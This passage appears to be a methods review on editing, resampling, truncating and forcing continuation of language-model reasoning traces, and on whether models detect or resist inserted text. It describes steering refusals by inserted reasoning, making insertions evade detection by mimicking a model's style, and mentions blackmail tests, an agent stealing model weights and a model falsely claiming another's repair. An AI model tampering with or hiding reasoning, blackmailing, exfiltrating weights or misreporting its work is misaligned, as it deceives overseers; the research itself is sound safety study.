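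A model that has worked out the correct answer can still adopt an edited one if it doesn't compare the two. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed one digit in the result of a long multiplication and showed DeepSeek-R1 the altered trace as its previous thinking. The model worked through the problem again and reached the correct final addition, but then wrote down the altered total. On a handful of word problems, three of five models had an average score indicating full adoption of the wrong digit. Models generally resisted more when more digits were wrong. The samples were very small, and the altered trace was in the user's message, so the result may not carry over to text in the model's own turn.

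Recovery also seems to depend on how much of its own reasoning a model can return to. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, began the traces of small and medium-sized DeepSeek models with reasoning about a different question. When asked, the larger models almost always recognised such text as irrelevant, but their accuracy still dropped sharply when their traces began with it. In 28 of the 30 failures that the researchers read, the largest model continued in the style of the inserted text.

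von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models usually recovered, including several from the same DeepSeek family. They changed traces that the models had written themselves, in most cases altering only one step and leaving the earlier reasoning intact. After a paragraph about slavery and the Civil War, one model noted that its problem was about a two-digit number and refocused. Edits close to the beginning did more damage. The problems were also ones that every model had already solved, which favours recovery.

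In some robotics experiments, researchers replaced all of the reasoning, leaving the system with little or none of its own to use. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), the replacement cut a navigation model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 72 to 12 percent, even though the camera images stayed the same. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a robot given a corrupted instruction regained 47.8 percentage points of success when it received the reasoning for the correct instruction. Corrupted reasoning with a correct instruction lowered success by 20.8 points.

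Repeating an edit can also overcome resistance. The essay *Steering models by editing their chain of thought* describes tests in five settings, including blackmail, and its conclusion is nearly the opposite of Macar and colleagues'. Foreign text changed behaviour in most settings, while resampling had little effect. But the foreign text appeared throughout the trace, about once in every tenth of its length, while resampling only removed certain phrases, and the model tended to express the same intention in other words. Macar and colleagues had instead used resampling to add a new consideration. In the setting with harmful requests, no method had much effect at first because the model refused almost immediately.

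The effect of inserted sentences also depends on the subject matter. When Macar and colleagues repeated their insertions on mathematics problems, 32.3 percent of resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9.2 percent of handwritten ones. This reverses the pattern in the blackmail scenario, but resampled sentences still had the largest average effect on a scale from 0 to 5.

These experiments suggest that models tend to follow an inserted passage when it states a decision, appears early or repeatedly, and doesn't contradict anything the model can easily check. They tend to ignore a vague remark in the middle of a well-developed argument. No single experiment varied all these conditions, so this is a hypothesis. If it holds for refusals, an experimenter using the same model and prompts could get a large effect by opening the trace with an explicit decision and almost none by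 inserting a mild doubt halfway through.

### Edits that change length

Editing a reasoning trace often changes how much the model writes afterwards. Von Recum and colleagues made seven kinds of edit at five points in the traces of nine models, then compared the length of each new trace, excluding the inserted text, with the original. Unrelated Wikipedia text lengthened the reasoning by more than 50 percent in all nine models, while random characters did so in only three.

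Paraphrasing the trace up to the chosen point had the opposite effect in most models, shortening the reasoning by about 60 percent in three and by 22 to 44 percent in four others. In the remaining two, the reasoning more than tripled in length. One of these, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote at least four times as much after every kind of edit, including a correct next step from another model. The extra length therefore looks more like an effect of the interruption than of the edit's content.

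Expressions of doubt help explain the difference. In unedited traces, about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share rose after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. After paraphrasing, it was only about 8 percent, apparently because the rewriting removed hesitant phrases and the model continued in the more confident style. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit.

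Editing a trace's content therefore also changes its length. If these percentages carried over to safety prompts, a 1,000-token trace from the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would grow to about 1,540 tokens after the Wikipedia text and shrink to about 380 after the paraphrase. A change in refusals could then come from the new content, the extra or missing reasoning, or both. Comparing only edited and unedited traces of equal length doesn't solve the problem, because the model may have ignored the edit in traces that stayed short.

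A sham edit shows how much change comes from editing itself. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show why one is needed, using edits to prompts. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions altered DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9 percent of the time, which could be mistaken for gender bias, but paraphrasing a sentence altered it 14.1 percent of the time. They recommend a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the edit under test. Inside a trace, though, paraphrasing is a questionable control because it can remove expressions of doubt and shorten the text that follows. A better sham edit would match the real one in tone as well as size, and the experimenter would still need to check its effect on length.

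### What resampling solves and leaves open

Resampling avoids much of this problem because the model writes the new sentence itself, in its own style. If that sentence makes the rest of the trace longer, the same could happen in normal use. The difficulty is choosing which samples to keep. A sentence selected because it expresses doubt may also mention a victim, a law or a specific flaw in the plan, and any of these, rather than the doubt, could change the outcome.

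In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem in reward models, which score the quality of answers. They had a language model rewrite texts to change one attribute, such as whether a film review was positive. The rewriting also tended to correct typing errors, so comparing the original and rewritten texts mixed the effect of sentiment with that of spelling. To fix this, they had the text rewritten a second time to restore the original sentiment, then compared the two rewritten versions, which both had corrected spelling.

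This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and their contribution to the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Neither condition is safe to assume for a trace. For example, mentioning a victim may matter only when the trace also expresses doubt. Rewriting would also make the sentences off-policy again. A partial alternative is to select two sets of resampled sentences, one expressing doubt and one not, that match on the other features the experimenter can identify.

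Rare content is hard to obtain by resampling. If the model expresses a concern at a given point once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 100 candidates has a 90 percent chance of containing no example, and collecting 20 examples would take about 20,000 candidates. An experimenter who skips the positions where no example appears will be left with those where the model was already inclined to raise the concern, and perhaps more easily swayed by it. If the off-policy edits cover every position, the comparison will favour resampling. Using only positions where both kinds of edit are available removes this bias, but the result then applies only to those positions, not to the rest of the trace.

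Resampling also doesn't restore the exact state the model was in. Experimenters usually re-enter the partial trace as new input, which alters the rounding errors much as a change in server load does. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect of this on small models solving school mathematics problems, at tokens where the model had nearly chosen a different token. Re-entering the text changed the sign of a token's estimated effect, or moved the estimate to or from zero, 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating the measurement from the saved state did.

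These errors roughly cancelled out, so averages over many positions are fairly safe, but lists of the most important tokens are less reliable. In Matteson's main test, the lists made from the saved state and from re-entered text had 68 percent of their combined tokens in common, compared with 84 percent for two lists made from the saved state. Software that fixes the order of the calculations removed the discrepancy completely. The discrepancy is probably smaller for whole sentences with 100 rollouts each than in that test, which used four continuations for each alternative token.

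The method takes a lot of compute because it needs many rollouts. With four models, 20 traces per model, 50 sentences per trace and 100 rollouts per sentence, an experiment would need 400,000 rollouts before any new sentence is inserted. Macar and colleagues call the compute required the main limitation of their approach, and suggest concentrating the resampling on the positions that matter most.

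## Traces cut short or forced to continue

With resampling, the model's own output determines when the reasoning ends. Researchers who want to set the length usually cut the trace off at a token limit or extend it past the point where the model would have stopped. Both methods take several steps, and each step changes something besides length.

### What a forced stop changes

Forcing a model to stop reasoning at a limit of, say, 1,000 tokens shortens only the traces that would have run longer, which tend to come from harder or more ambiguous prompts. The cut often falls in the middle of a thought. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, print a trace about whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. They cut it right after "But wait, maybe the answer is No", and the model answered yes. It may have answered from its earlier reasoning and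 disregarded the unfinished remark.

After cutting a trace short, the experimenter's software adds the marker that closes it. A model normally writes this marker once it has reached a conclusion, so a marker placed mid-thought is off-policy. Some experimenters insert an explanation before the marker. A stock phrase for Qwen3 models begins "Considering the limited time by the user", which introduces time pressure that was not in the prompt.

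Kou and colleagues tested whether this phrase mattered in a study of how often a model takes "some" to imply "not all". They compared runs without thinking to runs with capped thinking. At a cap of 1,024 tokens, thinking lowered the share of "not all" readings in one Qwen3 model by 21.8 percentage points with the phrase and by 24.4 with the closing marker alone. The phrase may matter more in short traces. At 128 tokens, thinking raised the share by 37.2 points with the phrase, but by only 16.2 when the researchers cut complete traces there and added just the marker. The second figure comes from a larger set of questions, which could also explain the gap.

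The experimenter may then write the opening of the answer, such as "Final Answer". This makes a usable answer more likely, but it also presupposes that the model will answer. That side effect is serious in a safety experiment, because the first few words of a reply can determine whether the model refuses.

Stopping the reasoning early can also cause the model to answer in the wrong format. In *ThinkLess*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) inserted the closing marker at different points in the reasoning of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Accuracy was lower when the marker came early, largely because the scoring program could not recognise the answers. On a multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, the model gave the correct number, 18, instead of the letter beside it. Correcting the format by hand recovered much of the lost accuracy.

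They then closed the trace as soon as it opened, with and without a short instruction about the answer's format. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Model | Full reasoning | Trace closed at once | Closed at once, with format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.3% | 58.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.8% | 71.0% | 73.1% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 60.3% | 58.3% | 60.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that early stopping harms the form of an answer and not the reasoning behind it, but the averages only partly support this. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, all three models stayed about four to five points below their full-reasoning scores even with the instruction. On the science benchmark GPQA, they scored higher without a trace than with one. Full-reasoning runs there averaged more than 5,000 tokens under a limit of about 8,000, so some probably hit the limit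 before answering.

Closing the trace did not end the reasoning either. Without the instruction, the smaller Qwen model's outputs still averaged 382 tokens, enough room for working in the visible answer. Recording the trace length as zero would understate how much the model had reasoned.

### Runs that end without an answer

If the experimenter sets a limit but doesn't force an answer there, some rollouts end in the middle of the trace. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) describes how such runs almost reversed a conclusion. Jo asked a small Qwen3 model whether to walk or drive to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking.

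In the first full run, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to help. The model gave the wrong answer in 45 to 95 percent of thinking rollouts, depending on the system prompt, compared with 85 to 100 percent without thinking. But 35 of the thinking rollouts contained no recommendation, and the limit had cut off 31 of those before the model could make one. Jo discovered this by reading the raw text, then reran all the thinking rollouts with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Every rollout finished, and the model was wrong in 85 to 100 percent of them, which left a benefit of only about five points. The size of the error is specific to this study, which covers one question and one model, but the same error can occur in any experiment that counts a missing answer as not wrong.

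In safety research, how experimenters count unfinished runs can determine whether an effect appears positive or negative. Suppose an experimenter runs a dangerous prompt 100 times each at low and high reasoning effort, with the same output limit. At low effort, all 100 runs finish and 30 are harmful. At high effort, 60 runs finish, 18 of them harmful, and the other 40 reach the limit without an answer.

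| The 40 unfinished rollouts count as | Harmful, low effort | Harmful, high effort | Apparent effect of higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Missing, and left out | 30% | 30% | None |
| Harmful | 30% | 58% | +28 points |

With N rollouts, of which H are harmful and U unfinished, a higher limit would have given a harmful-compliance rate somewhere in this range:

H / N ≤ rate ≤ (H + U) / N

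The range is as wide as the share of unfinished runs, which is 40 percentage points here. Excluding those runs gives a figure inside the range, but assumes they would have turned out like the finished ones. That is doubtful when measuring refusals, because drafting the requested help can make a trace long. If half of the 40 unfinished runs would have been harmful, the rate at high effort would be 38 percent, and more reasoning would have made the model less safe.

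Counting unfinished runs as safe can be correct if the question is only whether a product gives users dangerous content. If the product has the same length limit as the experiment and hides the trace, a run cut off during the reasoning gives the user nothing. But the result then applies to the product with that limit, and is little evidence of how reasoning affects the model's decision. The limit can also cut off a run partway through the visible answer, after the model has given some dangerous detail, and the experimenter has to grade that detail like any other.

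The simplest remedy is to raise the limit until almost every run finishes, and report the share of unfinished runs in each condition. Forcing an answer at the limit takes less compute but doesn't always produce one. When Kou and colleagues cut 1,800 traces from one recent Qwen model at several points, the model gave an invalid answer at one or more of those points in 1,163 traces. They dropped those traces and treated the results from the other 637 as only indicative.

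Unfinished reasoning can also make a commercial model look as if it benefits from extra thinking. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models thinking budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens. Accuracy on short factual questions rose by more than six points between 256 and 1,024 tokens, then levelled off. The researchers' explanation is that the models often could not finish their reasoning on the smaller budgets. If so, the gain reflects the harm from cutting reasoning short more than any benefit from thinking longer.

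### What a forced continuation changes

When software blocks the closing marker in a forced continuation, it makes the model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. It may also remove more than the marker. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, cut each response at the first sign that the model was wrapping up. In their published example, this deleted the line stating the final answer.

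An added "Wait" implies a doubt that may have no basis, because the model was about to stop. Aghajohari and colleagues cut the trace and added the cue up to 20 times per response, so a trace could contain 20 doubts that the model had not raised. If a response used up its 32,000 tokens without ending, they added a "Final Answer" heading and asked for a short conclusion. A single rollout could therefore be both forced to continue and forced to stop.

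In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, more forcing raised the average trace length from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while accuracy fell steadily. In one geometry problem, the model first reached the correct answer, 113, in 9,287 tokens and confirmed it after the early cues. After a later cue, it reopened steps it had already settled, ran into contradictions and finished with 15. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that the cue encourages second-guessing in a model that already checks its own work, and that the extra tokens "often overwrite useful partial work instead of extending it".

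One example isn't enough to establish that explanation, and some of the loss may have come from responses that ran out of tokens. Forcing lowered the scores of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on all four benchmarks, but a 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly on three of them, including a rise from 68.9 to 70.2 percent on AIME 2024.

The same researchers also lengthened reasoning without a cue. Every few thousand tokens, they erased most of the earlier reasoning, and the model continued from the question and the most recent part of its trace. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 percent on AIME 2024 with normal reasoning, 50.1 percent with "Wait" and 64.1 percent with the erasures. Like adding "Wait", erasing text changes more than length, because the model can't return to what was erased. But the drop to 50.1 percent evidently isn't an inevitable result of longer reasoning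 in this model.

### Natural and forced length compared

A researcher could defend forced continuation by showing that naturally long traces give similar results. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) offer such a check in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They set the trace length of two 32-billion-parameter models at 500-token steps from 500 to 16,000, adding "Wait" if a trace was too short and the closing marker when it reached the target. For a DeepSeek-R1 model, accuracy on 60 competition problems peaked at 55.8 percent at 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9 percent at 16,000, a decline they call "overthinking".

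To rule out an artefact of the forcing, they let the same model stop when it chose and compared the accuracy of those traces with that of forced traces in the same length range.

| Trace length in tokens | Natural | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000–8,000 | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| 10,000–12,000 | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 47.3% | 48.2% |

The figures for natural and forced traces never differ by more than a point. Beyond 10,000 tokens, the ratio of right-to-wrong answer changes to wrong-to-right changes was also similar, at 1.31 for natural traces and 1.42 for forced ones. If the word "Wait" were very harmful by itself, one might expect the forced traces to do clearly worse.

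The agreement is reassuring but not decisive, because problem difficulty confounds the natural column. Zhou and colleagues report that 78 percent of the 312 natural traces longer than 8,000 tokens came from the harder problems.

Suppose a model solves 80 percent of easy problems and 40 percent of hard ones, regardless of trace length. If three quarters of its naturally long traces come from hard problems, those traces are 50 percent accurate. An experimenter then forces long traces on an even mix of easy and hard problems by adding a cue to continue. The model would normally solve 60 percent of this mix, but the cue makes it abandon some correct answers, which lowers accuracy to 50 percent. Natural and forced long traces are then equally accurate, even though the natural figure results from the share of hard problems rather than from length, and the ten-point drop in the forced traces comes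 entirely from the cue.

On the full set of competition problems, forced accuracy rose from 53.8 to 55.8 percent between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, but in the comparison with natural traces it fell over roughly the same range. The forced traces in the comparison therefore probably came from a different mix of problems, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they chose those traces. A more convincing check would compare natural and forced traces of equal length on the same problem.

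The researchers also read 80 cases in which a correct answer became wrong, and classified 67.5 percent as genuine overthinking because the model explicitly reconsidered. In one, a correct count of 220 became 198 after a passage that began "Wait, I should double-check". In a forced trace, the experimenter may have inserted the "Wait". The researchers' automatic signs of overthinking also include "wait", so counting these signs could partly measure the intervention.

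The type of intervention also changes with the target length. At a target of 2,000 tokens, the software cuts nearly every trace short, while at 16,000 it extends most of them. Natural lengths lie in between, and 312 of 560 natural traces run past 8,000 tokens. If cutting and extending both reduce accuracy, it will tend to peak near the model's natural length, and that peak could reflect how little the experimenter intervened there.

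### Combining several methods

The design of Kou and colleagues is stronger because it varies length in several ways and includes controls for the added words. They used caps from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Thinking raised the share of "not all" readings at 128 tokens and at 512 (by 5.1 points), but lowered it at 1,024. A study that used only one of these caps would have missed the reversal.

Their protocol also draws eight natural samples per item and groups them by length. This removes the differences between items that complicate the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, but not differences in how the traces begin. To obtain longer traces, the protocol continues them past their natural stopping point. Each method has a different weakness, so if all three gave the same curve, a single artefact would be unlikely to explain it.

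Kou and colleagues tested whether the content of added words matters or only their presence. They opened the trace with one of three 26-token sentences. The first was about what the speaker intended, the second asked for careful step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked what the words strictly entail. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the sentence about intention raised the rate of "not all" readings of "some" from 15.4 to 29.5 percent. The rate was 10.3 percent with the second sentence and 9.0 percent with the third, so an extra sentence alone couldn't account for the rise. An earlier version of the neutral step-by-step sentence had only 16 tokens, and the researchers did not count it as a matched control. The result was less clear in the eight-billion-parameter model, where the rate was 12.8 percent after the sentence about intention and 9.0 percent after the one about strict meaning.

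A sham edit could serve as a control when an experimenter forces a model to continue reasoning by adding "Wait". In some rollouts, the experimenter would instead add a neutral connective of the same length, such as "Next". If only "Wait" changed the outcome, the doubt it expresses would be a more likely cause than the extra length.

Kou and colleagues plot their effects against realised length rather than the token limit, because the limit is a poor measure of how much the model reasoned. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens might increase average length only from 900 to 1,100, in which case the experiment tested an average of about 200 extra tokens per rollout, not 6,000. Only traces that reached the old limit can be affected, so if 10 percent did, the true refusal rate can't move by more than ten percentage points. A small effect may mean only that the new limit affected few traces.

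The main comparison should still be between assigned conditions, not realised lengths. The model's behaviour partly determines how long a trace becomes, so sorting rollouts by realised length brings back the confounding that the intervention was meant to remove. It is safer to compare all rollouts assigned to each limit, and to report alongside the result how many tokens the rollouts contained and how many rollouts reached the limit.

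### What carries over to refusals

These six studies cover mathematics, factual knowledge, everyday reasoning and the interpretation of language, but none measured refusals of dangerous requests. Their effect sizes, and even the direction of their effects, may not hold for safety. The problems with their methods do carry over, because safety researchers use the same limits, markers and cues, and answers can go missing on any topic.

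The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who allowed most of their fourteen models to say "I don't know". When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned at higher effort, its rate of false answers on one benchmark rose by about 25 points, and 95 percent of the new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. When the researchers lengthened a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning with "Wait", its rate of false answers fell by more than 12 points, mostly because it declined more often. Admitting ignorance is different from refusing to help with a crime, but the results show that longer reasoning can change whether a model answers at all. Both the model and the method differed between the two cases, so the results can't show which difference caused the opposite effects.

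"Wait" also poses a particular problem for refusals, because its effect can depend on what the model was about to do. Suppose the cue makes a model reverse its decision with probability q, whether it was going to refuse or comply. If p is the refusal rate without the cue, the new rate is:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

If the cue has a 10 percent chance of reversing each decision (q = 0.1), the refusal rate might fall from 90 to 82 percent on openly malicious prompts and rise from 20 to 26 percent on ambiguous ones. The cue would look dangerous on the malicious prompts and protective on the ambiguous ones, even though the chance of reversal is the same for both. Real models may be easier to move in one direction than the other. An experimenter can check this by recording the answer the model was about to give before each cue, and counting changes from refusal to compliance separately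 from changes from compliance to refusal.

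## Models that notice inserted text

An experimenter who inserts a sentence into a trace usually wants to know how its content affects the answer, but the model may also react to the fact that someone else wrote it. It is easy to confuse whether the text is off-policy, whether the model detects it, and whether the model resists it. Prefill detection means that the model, when asked, correctly reports that it did not write some of the text in its turn. Prefill resistance means that the model returns toward its usual behaviour after an insertion, whether or not it reports the insertion.

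Each can occur without the other two.

- **Off-policy text alone.** In the preference tests by Wang and colleagues, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 received arguments for options that it had consistently rejected. It almost never reported the text as foreign, and in most cases it went along with it.
- **Detection alone.** Suppose an experimenter copies a passage from a model's own rollout and puts it back in the same place, but the software leaves a stray formatting tag beside it. The passage is on-policy. The tag may still lead the model to report, correctly, that someone inserted the passage, even if it then continues as the passage suggests.
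- **Resistance alone.** Suppose a model complies with a request in 10 percent of rollouts. An experimenter keeps the first two sentences of one of those rollouts and resamples the rest. The model may refuse most of the time, as it usually does, although the sentences are its own and it has no reason to call them foreign.

### A test with harmless preferences

A model that refuses to continue a passage about seizing power may have recognised that it didn't write the passage, or it may reject such content whoever wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore built their main test from trivial choices, such as tea or coffee. They had GPT-5 write thousands of questions and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and used only the questions for which it chose the same option every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 652 questions.

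The researchers then tampered with the model's turn in three ways. In thinking tampering, they inserted a few sentences of reasoning that favored one option and stopped mid-sentence. In direct-answer tampering, they supplied the first 15 to 30 words of the visible answer. In past-round tampering, they invented a complete earlier answer, and the user then asked for a final choice.

In opposite-direction runs, the inserted text favoured the option the model normally rejects. In same-direction runs, which served as a control, it favoured the model's usual choice. In the main tests, the researchers instructed the model under test to write the text itself, so the style was fairly familiar, but the model would not normally have made the opposite-direction arguments.

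After each answer, the researchers asked the model whether all its earlier text was genuine. It could reply only "me" or "not me", without reasoning first. They asked the same question about untampered conversations, and combined the results:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of inserted texts reported as foreign + share of own texts reported as own)

Under opposite-direction tampering with its thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6 percent at detecting insertions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It never mistook its own text for an insertion, so this score means it caught about 35 percent of the insertions (2 × 67.6 − 100). It resisted in 48.6 percent of cases, meaning its final answer did not support the option in the inserted reasoning.

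The detection rate depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95 percent of thinking insertions under the most effective method. It was much more accurate when it could reason before answering, and less accurate when the question didn't mention tampering attacks. Warning the model before it answered the preference question also raised resistance, by 17 to 45 percentage points depending on the kind of tampering. But in untampered past-round conversations, the warning raised the rate of apparent resistance from 1 percent to 12 percent, so some of the added resistance may have been general suspicion of earlier text.

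### Style and preference

The correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08 across eight models, the three kinds of tampering and both directions. Models that were good at detecting a kind of insertion were hardly more likely to resist it.

The two can still be related within a single condition. The published figures imply roughly the following split for Claude Opus 4.5 under opposite-direction thinking tampering.

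| | Resisted | Went along |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the text as foreign | 24% | 11% |
| Did not report it | 25% | 40% |

The model resisted in about two thirds of the rollouts in which it reported the insertion, and in fewer than two fifths of the others. This doesn't show that recognition caused the resistance, because the question about authorship came after the answer. A model that had abandoned the inserted argument could notice the insertion because its reasoning and its answer disagreed. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 called its turn suspicious because the thinking favored saltwater but the answer was freshwater.

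To find out what causes each reaction, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the insertions while keeping the arguments the same. Rewording multiplied the odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen) that Claude Opus 4.5 would report an insertion by 4.7. Having the insertion argue for the option the model disliked multiplied them by only 1.7. The direction of the argument multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while rewording had little consistent effect. Detection also depended on style in the two other Anthropic models, but in Gemini 3 Flash it depended on direction and not on style.

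The link between direction and resistance comes partly from how the researchers measured resistance. A model is unlikely to move away from text that supports its usual choice, even when the text is very unlike its own. Still, the result makes a return to the usual answer poor evidence that the model detected an edit.

Experimenters can make insertions harder to detect by imitating the model's style. When the researchers gave the writer of the inserted text five of the model's normal answers as examples, Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34 to 6 percent for tampered thinking and from 35 percent to zero for direct answers. Resistance fell by less, so an insertion that passes a detection test can still provoke resistance.

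### Misleading cues

A model can correctly report an insertion for reasons largely unrelated to recognising its own writing. In the tests on Claude, the inserted thinking appeared in an imitation thinking block in the visible reply. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned an unusual structure, chiefly the visible thinking tag, in 97 percent of its explanations for flagging these insertions. The detection rate might be lower in native reasoning, where such a tag would not stand out. But the tag may not fully explain the detections, because the untampered thinking examples that Wang and colleagues print begin with the same tag, and the model accepted its own text as genuine.

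Hidden formatting caused a similar problem in longer transcripts. Inspect, the researchers' evaluation software, added tags containing coded message identifiers to some of GPT-5.2's replies when it reloaded them. People reading the transcripts in Inspect could not see these tags, but the models received them, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence of tampering. On one set of chat transcripts, leaving the tags in changed the model's attribution rate by 24 percentage points. Experimenters need to check the raw text sent to the model because the version on screen may be incomplete.

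Some models also seemed to take a repair's success as a sign that they had made it. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful software repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had carried out, and added "I remember the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and denied making most of its own successful repairs, so a test that used only other models' work would have made it look excellent at recognizing work that wasn't its own.

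Models rarely mention an insertion unless someone asks. Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue ordinary conversations, most of which contained a replaced assistant message. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its continuations. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier account by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same group, also described models' ability to notice insertions as inconsistent and shallow. A model's failure to mention an insertion therefore doesn't prove that it would accept the text as its own.

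### Results from open models

Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems in an earlier paper, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (2025). These models also rarely flagged edits to their reasoning, although they were more likely to notice edits that contradicted instructions or affected decisions.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) summarise that work and extend it to newer systems. They tested gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 reasoning model on science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions. They edited half the traces and warned the models that the traces might have been edited. The models generally detected edits only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly so. Without a warning, detection stayed at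 chance.

The models were not consistently better at noticing edits in their own traces than in other models' traces. This suggests that they were looking for oddities in the reasoning rather than recognising their own style. Kimi K2.5, for instance, noticed a deletion because the reasoning covered answer options A to G and then skipped to I.

When the researchers said they had inserted a sentence and asked models where, the models found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of general-knowledge traces. They located deleted or paraphrased steps only a few percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was on topic but didn't follow from the reasoning, the models' accuracy at telling edited traces from unedited ones fell below chance. If an experimenter writes a doubt about a dangerous request into a trace, that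 doubt is more like the on-topic sentence than the rainforest one.

These results don't rule out strong detection in commercial models. Napa and colleagues tested only models available by May 2026, and they could not test the leading commercial ones because the developers don't let outsiders prefill the reasoning. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had 14 models rate how likely it was that someone had replaced a message. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, giving a replaced message a higher rating than an original one about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Several older OpenAI models did worse than guessing.

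### Recognition without a report

A model can respond differently to foreign text even if it never reports it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token. For next-token probabilities p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and it rises as more continuations become plausible. After training as assistants, the models had entropy three to four times lower on their own text than on off-policy text. The researchers also had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. This difference was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion.

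Even a few inserted words can affect a model's output if they conflict with what it was about to write. When asked to think of a food, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tended to settle on one before it produced any tokens. Inserting "Haggis is" at the start of its answer led to higher entropy over the rest of the answer than inserting the same words after a request to describe haggis.

G. and Lindsey then asked the Llama model whether someone had inserted the opening of its answer. When they replaced its stored internal record of the general question with the record of the specific one, the model mostly stopped labeling haggis and similar openings as inserted. Conversely, when they changed the stored question so that it no longer matched an answer the model had generated itself, the model labeled that answer as inserted. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the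 model seems to compare the question with the answer only when asked whether the opening was inserted.

These verdicts drew on information outside the internal directions that the researchers had linked to entropy and to surprise at incoming tokens. Explicit reports and the change in certainty therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms, at least in this older model on simple prompts. A model that answers "me" may still have processed the inserted text differently from its own. Higher entropy also makes the continuation more variable, which could change the answer or the length of the trace even if the model doesn't report tampering.

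### Recognising the text or objecting to it

Suppose an experimenter inserts a thought such as "I could explain how to make this weapon" and the model refuses. The model may have detected that the thought was inserted, or it may have refused because of the thought's content and would have done so even if it had generated the sentence itself.

Evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that Claude Opus 4.5, at least, resists inserted text because it objects to the content. They repeated their test with 331 questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. Under thinking tampering, resistance rose from 48.7 percent on the harmless preferences to 86.8 percent, while balanced detection accuracy fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent, close to chance. Almost none of the 493 resisting responses they examined attributed the inserted text to someone else. The model called the question loaded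 or treated the text as its own mistake. For example, after the researchers inserted a made-up answer that waking a niece for school was immoral, the model changed its verdict and said it had been "overthinking it".

A different test by the same researchers seems to show the opposite, but it may not measure recognition at all. They gave models transcripts in which an AI agent had taken seriously harmful actions, such as stealing a model's weights. Claude Opus 4.5 said that 88 percent of these transcripts were not its own work. But the researchers had no transcripts of comparable misconduct by the model itself, and it might have disowned those too, because it doesn't associate itself with such behaviour.

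To separate the two explanations, an experiment must vary the inserted text's content and its author independently. Resampling can produce the model's own version of a harmful thought, and another model or a person can write a foreign version with the same meaning and length. A neutral thought, also in both versions, serves as a sham edit. The table shows invented refusal rates for such an experiment.

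| Inserted thought | Model's own wording | Foreign wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 90% |
| In favour of helping | 70% | 85% |

The model refuses 70 percent of the time after a harmful thought of its own and 85 percent of the time after one in foreign wording. Foreign wording therefore adds 15 points, and it does so only when the thought is harmful. An experimenter who saw only the 85 percent might attribute all of those refusals to the model recognising the thought as foreign and ignoring it, but the 70 percent can be explained without such recognition.

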